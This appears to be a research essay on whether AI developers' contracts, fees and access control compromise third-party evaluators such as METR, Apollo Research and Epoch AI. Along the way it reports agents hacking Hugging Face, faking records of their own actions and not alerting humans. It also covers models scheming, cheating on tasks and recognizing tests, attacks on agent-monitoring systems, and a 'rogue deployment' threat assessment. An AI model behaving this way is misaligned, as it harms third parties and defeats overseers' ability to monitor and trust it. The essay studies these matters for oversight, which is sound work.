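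Many AI safety organizations have income from other sources, which is their greatest advantage over rating agencies. In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) treats diverse sources of fees as the key private safeguard of an auditor's honesty, and donations can serve the same purpose. METR could lose tens of millions of dollars in future gifts if donors learned that it had suppressed a finding. A for-profit evaluator lacks this protection unless it has many other customers.

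Fixed fees also help. Rating agencies typically got paid only if the issuer used the rating, so an agency that gave an unwelcome opinion could go unpaid for work it had already done.

A favourable AI evaluation is also worth less to the client than a high credit rating. A high rating immediately lowers a company's borrowing costs, and some pension funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, as Becker and Milbourn point out. Few customers or regulators yet insist on a good report from an AI evaluator, so developers have less reason to press for one. This may change if governments adopt the recommendation in *Frontier AI Auditing* to require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. If a large contract depended on the result, developers would have much more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so governments should decide who chooses the auditor before they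 introduce such a requirement.

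## What evaluation contracts let a developer control

A contract can forbid an evaluator to publish a bad result, while a fee might only make it reluctant to do so. Refusing the fee does not remove this problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that a frontier company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only grants access. METR charges OpenAI nothing, yet it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

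The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI, which published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. Read literally, some of them let OpenAI stop an evaluator from publishing almost anything it learns from an unreleased model. OpenAI says it reviews reports only to protect confidential information and check facts.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative". Two of the clauses call the evaluator a "Supplier" and the other refers to a "Receiving Party" and a "Researcher", so they may come from different agreements. An evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms, along with others that OpenAI did not publish.

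The supplier's publication clause lets an evaluator use its "work product" for research, academic publication and education if the use is non-commercial and reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. OpenAI must also approve the use in writing before any publication or disclosure. Because this approval is a separate condition, OpenAI could reject a report that contained no confidential information. The clause lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline for a reply.

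The ban on commercial use matters most to evaluators with several clients. An evaluator that wrote a new test for OpenAI could ask to describe it in a paper, but might breach the agreement by selling the test to Anthropic. Apollo Research could face a similar problem if it used such work to improve Watcher, its monitoring product. The excerpts don't define "work product", so it is unclear whether the term includes tests the evaluator wrote before the engagement.

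The supplier's confidentiality clause covers almost everything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products, customers and research, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The publication clause also makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential. An evaluator's conclusions are therefore confidential as soon as it reaches them, and it may not be able to tell readers that OpenAI had an approval right or what OpenAI paid. Information that is already public is exempt, so OpenAI made it easier for evaluators to discuss these terms by publishing them.

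The researcher's clause is less restrictive. It ends the confidentiality duty after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers don't need OpenAI's approval to publish noncommercial work based on a model's public version. A further exception covers information that the evaluator can prove it developed independently, through people who never had access to OpenAI's secrets. A small organization may have no such people unless it keeps its project teams apart, as METR does.

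### One finding under these terms

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model on June 1, 2027, and finds that it deletes records users would need to find its mistakes. OpenAI releases the model on June 15. The table shows what the evaluator could say about the fault under the published wording.

| Date | Supplier's clauses | Researcher's clause |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2027 | Nothing publicly without OpenAI's written approval | The same, unless a law or court requires disclosure |
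| After release, if the public version has the fault | Still needs written approval | Can publish noncommercial research based on the public version |
| After release, if OpenAI has fixed the fault | Still needs written approval | Still needs written approval |
| June 2029 | Still needs written approval, with no end date in the excerpts | Can probably speak freely, unless the finding is a trade secret |

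On June 2, the evaluator can report the fault to OpenAI but can't warn the public or a business that plans to use the model. The excerpts contain nothing about voluntary reports to regulators. Even when a law or court requires disclosure, the evaluator must try to limit it and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings under the researcher's clause. Whistleblower laws might protect an employee who warned a regulator anyway, depending on the country.

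Once OpenAI releases a version of a model, that version's outputs no longer count as confidential on the ground that the model is non-public, because the publication clause defines a non-public model by its status on the proposed publication date. But the evaluator's work product remains confidential under the other clause. The definition of a non-public model also includes "versions and snapshots", so results from an early checkpoint or a copy without safeguards could stay secret for as long as OpenAI keeps that version private.

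The evaluator could instead buy ordinary access and look for the fault in the public model. METR says it can freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depend only on information that is now public. A supplier's right to do the same would be less certain, because it promises to use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI. If it knew where to look only because of that work, OpenAI could argue that repeating the test broke the promise.

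If OpenAI had fixed the fault, the new test would find nothing. Customers and regulators might still want to know about the fault, since it could return in the next model.

The two-year limit is also unclear. It runs from the "disclosure" of the information, which is easy to date for a document that OpenAI handed over. But the evaluator discovered this fault itself, so the period might begin when it got access to the model or when it reported the finding. OpenAI might also call the finding a trade secret, and it's unclear from the excerpt who would decide. Few people may still be using the model by 2029, given that METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than eight months apart.

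### How OpenAI says it uses its approval right

OpenAI says its review ensures "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". It names three reports that evaluators published afterwards: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5.

METR's experience supports this account. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described an "informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about safety. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. It repeated both statements in June 2026. But it also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

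OpenAI can use a broad right narrowly, but an informal understanding that it will do so offers little protection if a report threatens an important launch or new managers take over the review. The three published reports are also weak evidence of how OpenAI treats unwelcome findings, because an evaluator whose report was blocked might be unable to say so without breaking its contract.

Whether a claim is accurate is easier to dispute than whether it is confidential. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on how METR counted cheating. Even when METR discarded the runs with cheating, its estimate of 71 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A developer could sincerely object that any of these estimates was misleading.

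OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the claim under test, the exact system, the computing budget and the checks for cheating. Its list omits who paid, who approved the text and what the evaluator had to remove, though these details would help readers just as much.

Confidentiality also affects what evaluators say outside their reports. METR warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because outsiders could use such denials to work out what METR does have. A journalist who asks about an unreleased model may therefore get no answer even when METR knows nothing about it. METR also lists forecasting on public prediction markets as an easy way to leak inside knowledge.

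### Terms at Anthropic, Google and other developers

Most of what is known about Anthropic's terms comes from its dispute with embedded evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what these evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in talks with some evaluators.

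Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions.

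That would improve on the terms OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research for their review of its monitoring system that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the nonprofits could not independently disclose that it had done so.

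Apollo Research got better terms in November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The main restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee described a problem that left no written record, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them, although Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined.

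An evaluator can avoid a special agreement by testing a public model as an ordinary customer, but it must then accept the developer's terms of service. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined these terms at nine developers and counted six that restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which *Silent Updates* argues could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

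The problem is probably smaller for charities than the figure of six suggests, because few of them sell anything that competes with a model. Apollo is more exposed because its product Watcher competes with monitors that developers build themselves.

### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI's work for OpenAI shows how a confidentiality term can mislead people who never signed the contract. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems. The problems were unpublished, so models were unlikely to have been trained on the answers. Fortune (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored just over 25%.

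That day, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. They had signed NDAs, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or put them in shared online editors. Many assumed that no AI company would see their work.

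Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was still preparing those 50 as a separate set, and OpenAI would see the questions but not the answers. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. This let OpenAI, but not its rivals, study most of the test in detail.

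Epoch was late to name OpenAI publicly because it needed OpenAI's permission. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

Epoch has given different accounts of what the contract let it disclose. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, replied to the contractor that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. If so, Epoch could have warned them without naming OpenAI. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch had told only some contributors about the industry funding, and apologized.

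It is not clear that the arrangement distorted o3's score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied having used them to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it tested the model on the withheld problems. Critics replied that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could use them to compare experimental versions of a model and so improve it.

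The damage to trust is easier to establish. Some contributors might have refused to help OpenAI measure its progress, but they could not make that choice because Epoch did not tell them about OpenAI's involvement. Readers of the o3 result also did not know that OpenAI had most of the answers.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its client list now includes OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath and in two related projects in 2026. Before accepting work, Epoch asks whether the results will be public and whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". It presents these as considerations and allows exceptions to publication, so they are weaker than a rule against restrictive contracts. Philanthropists have also funded some later work on FrontierMath, including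 through a $70,000 grant for improvements in 2025.

### Clauses that would protect an evaluator

Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A contract can protect both without letting developers block the publication of unfavorable findings.

A useful contract term sets a deadline for the developer's review, after which silence counts as consent. Ten working days should usually be enough. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report ten days after first getting access to the model, so this deadline would give the developer more time to read the report than METR had to produce it. An evaluator with an urgent finding could ask for a shorter deadline.

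The contract should also list the grounds on which a developer can object, such as the exposure of model weights, customers' data or instructions for an attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a narrow right to redact sensitive information, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether the redactions are material to its conclusions. If the definition of sensitive information covers the evaluator's entire work product, as in OpenAI's supplier clauses, the developer can redact everything. A developer that disputes the facts could publish a reply alongside the report. The two sides could agree in advance on a neutral lawyer to settle disputes over secrecy within a few days.

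The evaluator should be free to name its client, disclose any payment or free model use, and say who could edit the report. A developer may want to hide an engagement before release because it would reveal that a new model is coming, but that reason no longer applies once the model is public. Contributors like the FrontierMath mathematicians need to know about the engagement before they start work, under an NDA if necessary.

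Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. Leaked questions can end up in training data, which makes later scores meaningless, and tests of hacking ability may contain dangerous information. But when evaluators run a test on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current arrangements do too little to prevent this. A contract can require the developer to keep no record of the tests. OpenAI says it offers this "where needed", but METR did not have this protection when it was given access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning.

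When an evaluator finds a serious fault, the most important contract term is permission to contact a regulator without the developer's approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends taking serious or unresolved concerns first to the developer's board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government body if that fails. Developers should find this easier to accept than immediate publication, because a regulator can keep the details secret.

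Existing rules do not fully replace such a clause. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But this duty falls on the developer, and a fault an evaluator finds in testing may not count as an incident if it has not yet caused harm.

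With these protections, the evaluator in the earlier example could warn a regulator on June 2, 2027. If it also sent OpenAI a draft that day, it could publish by June 16, one day after the model's release, instead of possibly waiting until 2029.

An evaluator's ability to get such terms depends on whether it can afford to turn down the contract. Besiroglu said Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a "non-negotiable" condition. FAR.AI says it has refused restrictive contracts, and METR has since obtained agreements without approval rights, but both have large donations to support them. A new evaluator that needs its first client has much less bargaining power, and Anthropic reserves its approval right for new evaluators. They would have more bargaining power if established evaluators all published and insisted on the same minimum terms, because a developer could not then get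 weaker terms by switching to another established evaluator.

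## Whether clients have steered AI evaluators or softened their criticism

Contracts show what developers could do to an evaluator's report, but there is less evidence of what they have done. The best evidence comes from METR, which does not charge developers. METR has twice disclosed that its wish to stay on good terms with developers affected how it handled a report. No evaluator appears to have disclosed that a fee had a similar effect, but none has described a paid engagement in as much detail.

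### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

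Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and each company decided which parts of its private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

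The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on earlier engagements, in which METR had to submit some reports for approval.

However, any company could leave the project without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its private information. If the company with the weakest safeguards had left, the public would have read a report on the other three and thought the industry safer than it was, even if every sentence in the report was true. None of the four named companies left, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. Each company could also threaten to leave while METR was deciding what to write.

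The companies could also remove or anonymize any private information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims.

METR held back in other ways. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

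METR lists leaving out unflattering claims that were both weak and beside the point among the effects of its need for good relations with developers. Any careful author would leave out such claims, but METR doesn't say whether it was as strict about flattering ones. Avoiding comparisons between the four companies probably hurt readers more, because a regulator would want to know which had the weakest monitoring and METR was well placed to tell them.

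METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. Its main conclusion was unwelcome to all four companies, which supports that defence. METR also says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the same work the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date. Both statements can be true because so little work of this kind had been done before.

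METR's admissions are strong evidence that its relationships affected the report's presentation, since it had no reason to invent something that could damage its reputation. Its assurance about the conclusions is weaker evidence, because METR is judging its own work and outsiders cannot see the private reports.

### Fees and access

No company paid METR for this assessment, so fees cannot explain what it left out. A developer can influence an evaluator by threatening to stop buying its services, or by withholding access to the developer's next unreleased model, internal data or staff time.

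Developers can influence evaluators through payment and through access, and the two need different remedies. Refusing or capping fees makes an evaluator less dependent on developers' money, but a developer can still deny it access. A law requiring developers to give evaluators access would prevent that, but a paid evaluator might still soften a report in the hope of another contract.

Access matters far more to METR than any likely fee. A $400,000 fee would be less than 1% of what donors recently promised it, while most of its model evaluations depend on developers' cooperation. A commenter on METR's summary of the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. An evaluator that charges for its work, such as Apollo Research, can lose both income and access if one developer turns against it.

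### The Hugging Face investigation

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

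OpenAI paid no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free API credits to analyse the records. Without the credits, METR would have had to raise a large sum from donors or do a much smaller investigation.

**The questions.** On July 29, the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched ones that METR had published the day before:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
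- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test, but the question was reasonable. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

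**What lay out of scope.** The excluded questions matter more than the added one. OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later. But OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine:

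- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes worked

These questions bear most directly on whether OpenAI was at fault and whether it could happen again. OpenAI published its own account the same day the investigators published theirs. According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight*, OpenAI said that its monitors were not running during the tests, but that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. The investigators had not seen that account, and checking it was outside their scope. Readers might easily have assumed that the outside investigation supported it.

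**Access.** METR set out in advance what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares these requirements with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
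| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said that it had also locked its own researchers out of the internal model.

On their first two visits, the investigators saw a selection of about 285 transcripts, which held only about 30% of the relevant activity. They pointed out this gap in a draft, and OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a much larger set. They discovered only on that third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of the records of their own actions. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitation, which is the best evidence that it was not trying to hide what had happened. But if OpenAI had not shared the larger set, the public might never have learned about the faked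 records, one of the most worrying findings.

The investigators sent OpenAI six drafts between August 1 and August 21, and OpenAI gave four rounds of feedback. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of their work. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

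The investigators also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback. Two months earlier, METR had said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report did not change the tone. The later changes are the clearest documented case of a developer affecting how an AI evaluator worded its findings. The investigators don't say whether the changes made the report milder, and some may only have corrected unfair or confusing passages.

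Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stand by their main claims. Their motive was partly public-spirited, since other investigators would also suffer if developers stopped inviting them, but they still wrote the report with OpenAI's reaction in mind.

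The published findings were still severe. About 700 agents joined the attack, many recognized that it was outside their task, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. The report was 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The investigators could also publish their own views. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of them called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI had also used the phrase "warning shot", so only the claim that it might be the last went further than the company's own judgement. OpenAI's terms did not stop Cotra from criticizing the system under which she had worked. MINT reports that she went further still, arguing that outside access should not depend on a company's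 discretion.

### Critical findings by evaluators that work with developers

Evaluators with close ties to developers have often published findings that developers would not have chosen. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem. Apollo normally charges for evaluations, but whether Anthropic paid for this one does not appear to be public.

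In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR lists this work among the risk assessments for which it accepts no compensation. The table gives other examples and shows whether the developer paid.

| Critical finding | Evaluator | Did the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
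| An early Claude Opus 4 was unfit for release | Apollo Research | Not public |
| Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model Apollo had seen | Apollo Research | Not public |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents had new vulnerabilities | METR | No |
| Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research | METR | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software | METR | No |
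| About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | METR, with Redwood Research's Greenblatt | No, apart from free model use |

These cases show that evaluators who depend on a developer for access can still criticize it. They provide little evidence about the effect of fees, because the developer is not known to have been paying the evaluator in any of the six. If Apollo disclosed payment in each report, as SecureBio does, the first two cases might show that a paid evaluator can be just as blunt.

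The developers did not visibly punish these critics. Anthropic let Apollo test Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, after Apollo's advice about the earlier model. It gave METR employee-level access five months after METR criticized its risk report. OpenAI signed new agreements with both organizations less than three months after the Hugging Face report. An evaluator that fears losing access over an honest report can consider these examples when deciding what to publish.

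But evaluators may have limited their criticism to what they expected developers to tolerate. The table also leaves out anything that developers stopped evaluators from publishing, so readers can't tell from it how often that happened.

### Whether clients changed what evaluators study

A client could also influence which subjects an evaluator studies. Comparing an organization's research before and after it took on clients might reveal this, but there is little to compare for the two largest specialist evaluators.

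Apollo Research won its first contracts soon after it launched in 2023, so there is little earlier work to compare with what it published afterward. Its main subject has stayed the same. It published an article on strategic deception by AI in September 2023, and in March 2025 it reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified when it was taking an alignment test. In July 2026, it found that the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use in practice makes models more likely to do whatever they predict their grader will reward. A company that wanted only to please developers would have had little reason to publish that result.

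Apollo's newer proposals could support either side. In Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), the company divides the outside reviews of training that it wants into three kinds:

- **Checkpoint tests** look for signs of scheming in versions of the model saved during training.
- **Data inspections** check whether the training material rewarded such behaviour.
- **Process reviews** examine what the developer did when it noticed a problem.

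A process review could show that a developer had merely trained a model to hide its bad reasoning, a finding few developers would welcome. But Apollo intends to carry out these reviews itself, so it would gain work if they became standard. OpenAI agreed to a related project four months later.

METR began by testing new models before their release. In 2026 it also reviewed developers' risk reports, tested their monitoring systems by attacking them, and investigated an incident, all of which require more access to a company. METR and Apollo have therefore both moved towards work inside developers, but only Apollo charges for it, which suggests that fees were not the main cause. Greater access may have caused the shift, because an organization that is allowed to see new evidence will want to study it.

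However, evidence from two organizations is not enough to show whether clients have steered evaluators. AI agents became much more capable over the same period, and developers began to use them heavily for their own work, so a sensible evaluator might have changed its priorities anyway. Developers may also choose evaluators that already want to study what the developers want to know. Staff departures, such as those of two Apollo co-founders who left for Goodfire, can also change an organization's research.

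### The argument that evaluation serves developers whoever pays

Some sceptics think evaluators are subordinate to developers even when donors or taxpayers pay them. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI corporations*, the ControlAI adviser who opposes evaluation work argues that developers decide which evaluators get access, when they get it and what they may disclose, and that the evaluators' "partnerships" are good publicity for the companies.

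The essay gives two pieces of direct evidence. The first is that unnamed insiders told its author they could not publicly say or do anything against AI companies without losing access to models. Their claim is weak evidence by itself because it is anonymous, second-hand and doesn't name a developer that made such a threat. METR's admissions make the fear believable, but its criticism of Anthropic shows that the insiders' claim is too sweeping. The second is an interview in which METR's chief executive said she would not describe METR's work up to then as "actually providing meaningful oversight". She was referring partly to METR's early tests under restrictive NDAs, and its terms have since improved.

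The adviser's broader objections are that tests achieve little unless a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, and that evaluators draw attention and money away from campaigns for such laws. In the comments, a critic of the essay replied that several places have passed AI laws and that evaluators helped bring some of them about. Another commenter added that lawmakers will find it easier to require evaluations if capable evaluators already exist. But a law that lets developers choose the auditor, as in Illinois, would not resolve the sceptics' concern about independence.

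The other objection is about the burden of proof. The adviser thinks developers should have to show that their work is safe, whereas evaluators let them continue until someone else shows that it is dangerous. This objection applies to many tests of a model's abilities, but less to METR's reviews of risk reports, in which the developer has to make a case for safety and METR looks for weaknesses in it.

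Evaluators defend their role mainly by pointing to what developers would do without them. Apollo Research doubts that developers will look hard for well-hidden scheming, and argues that outsiders have no reason to trust a developer's word that it found none. An evaluator can study the confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion, which makes a true claim of safety more credible. But the sceptics say developers gain this credibility too easily.

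Evaluators have sometimes withheld their support when a developer hadn't earned it. Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 and later declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Sceptics are right that developers gain publicity from evaluations, but wrong to treat every evaluation as an endorsement.

The Hugging Face investigation drew similar complaints. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader praised the work but said nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact the report, cut off free tokens or refuse to invite the investigators next time. Another objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. Other readers thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

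As a remedy, many of the critics and the evaluators want access that a company cannot refuse. The reader who denied that the report was independent pointed to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, as a model. Developers often reply that they must protect trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects this argument in the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*. She notes that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

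### How to separate the effects of fees and access

An experiment could measure the two kinds of influence directly. Experimenters would randomly assign 200 qualified researchers to four equal groups. Each researcher would review the same mock risk report, which would contain ten deliberate faults, such as a survey that counted missing answers as negative.

| | Developer decides who may test its next model | Independent body guarantees access to the next model |
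|---|---|---|
| **Developer pays, and may hire the reviewer again** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Independent fund pays** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Everyone would receive the same fee, so no group would have more reason to work hard. Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of the developer's money, and comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4 would show the effect of its control over access. A real developer would have to take part and make real decisions about whom to hire and admit, because otherwise the reviewers would have nothing to lose.

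Each reviewer would first list the faults privately for the experimenters, then write a report for the developer. Any fault found only in the private list would be one the reviewer had noticed but chosen not to mention. Readers who did not know which group a report came from could also score how harshly it was worded.

If the number of faults reviewers reported had a standard deviation of two, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.8 faults due to either fees or access. It could detect that fees and access worsen each other's effects only if the extra effect of combining them were about twice as large. A short exercise might also understate the pressure on an organization whose staff could lose their jobs.

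Existing evaluators could provide more realistic evidence. Researchers could compare the wording of SecureBio's paid and unpaid reports, allowing for the fact that the companies it charges may differ from those it doesn't. METR could have one team assess a model with the developer's cooperation while another assessed the public version as an ordinary customer. The developer would pay neither team, so any difference in tone on the findings they shared would probably come from the first team's relationship with the developer.

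Old drafts might be the best evidence of whether clients have softened evaluators' criticism. METR has private and public versions of its Frontier Risk Report, and the investigators wrote six drafts of their Hugging Face report before publishing it. If future agreements let an independent researcher read such drafts after two years, they could count the criticisms that were dropped and check which ones the developer had objected to.

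## Whether contract income makes funding more secure

Clients can put pressure on an evaluator, but so can a donor who supplies most of its budget. Supporters of paid work argue that contracts make an organization more secure because it can survive losing any one source of money. This depends on how much the contracts earn after costs and whether the organization could lose its clients and donors at the same time.

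### Measuring concentration

A concentration index measures how heavily an organization relies on a few sources of income. It is the sum of the squares of each source's share of total income. A charity with one donor scores 1, and a charity with ten donors who give equal amounts scores 0.1.

Suppose a charity has an income of $900,000. One donor gives 80% of it and two others give 10% each:

0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.66

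The charity then signs a $100,000 contract, which makes up 10% of its new income of $1 million. The main donor's share falls to 72%, and the other two donors' shares fall to 9% each:

0.72² + 0.09² + 0.09² + 0.10² ≈ 0.54

If the main donor left, the charity would now have $280,000 instead of $180,000. But it would have to spend most of the extra $100,000 on the work it had promised the client. The index counts contract revenue as if the charity could spend it on anything, so it exaggerates the benefit.

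Some real charities depend even more on one funder. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about 98% of the gift money that Epoch AI lists for 2026. Epoch would need about $3 million in contracts to get 10% of its income from clients, and Coefficient would still supply 88%. The comparison is rough because the list leaves out small gifts and Epoch may spend the largest one over several years.

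### When gifts and contracts fail together

The index also does not account for correlation, the tendency of two sources to rise and fall together. Suppose a charity has one donor and one client, and each has a 10% chance of stopping payment in a given year. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1%.

Now suppose that both depend on the AI industry, which has a 10% chance of a slump. In a slump, each source has a 55% chance of stopping, and in a normal year each has a 5% chance. Each source still has a 10% chance of stopping overall, but the chance of losing both is now:

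(0.10 × 0.55²) + (0.90 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.3%

The charity is more than three times as likely to lose all its income, although its concentration index has not changed. The correlation between its income sources in this example is only 0.25, where 0 means that the sources are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together.

A slump might not affect developers and donors equally. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, so it could keep paying for evaluations long after a fall in its share price had reduced its shareholders' donations. But evaluation is mostly voluntary, and a developer that wanted to save money or released fewer models could easily buy less.

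### Donors' stakes in AI companies

The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that the organizations that check AI companies depend on donors with ties to those companies. Other records support this, though some of the essay's figures are wrong.

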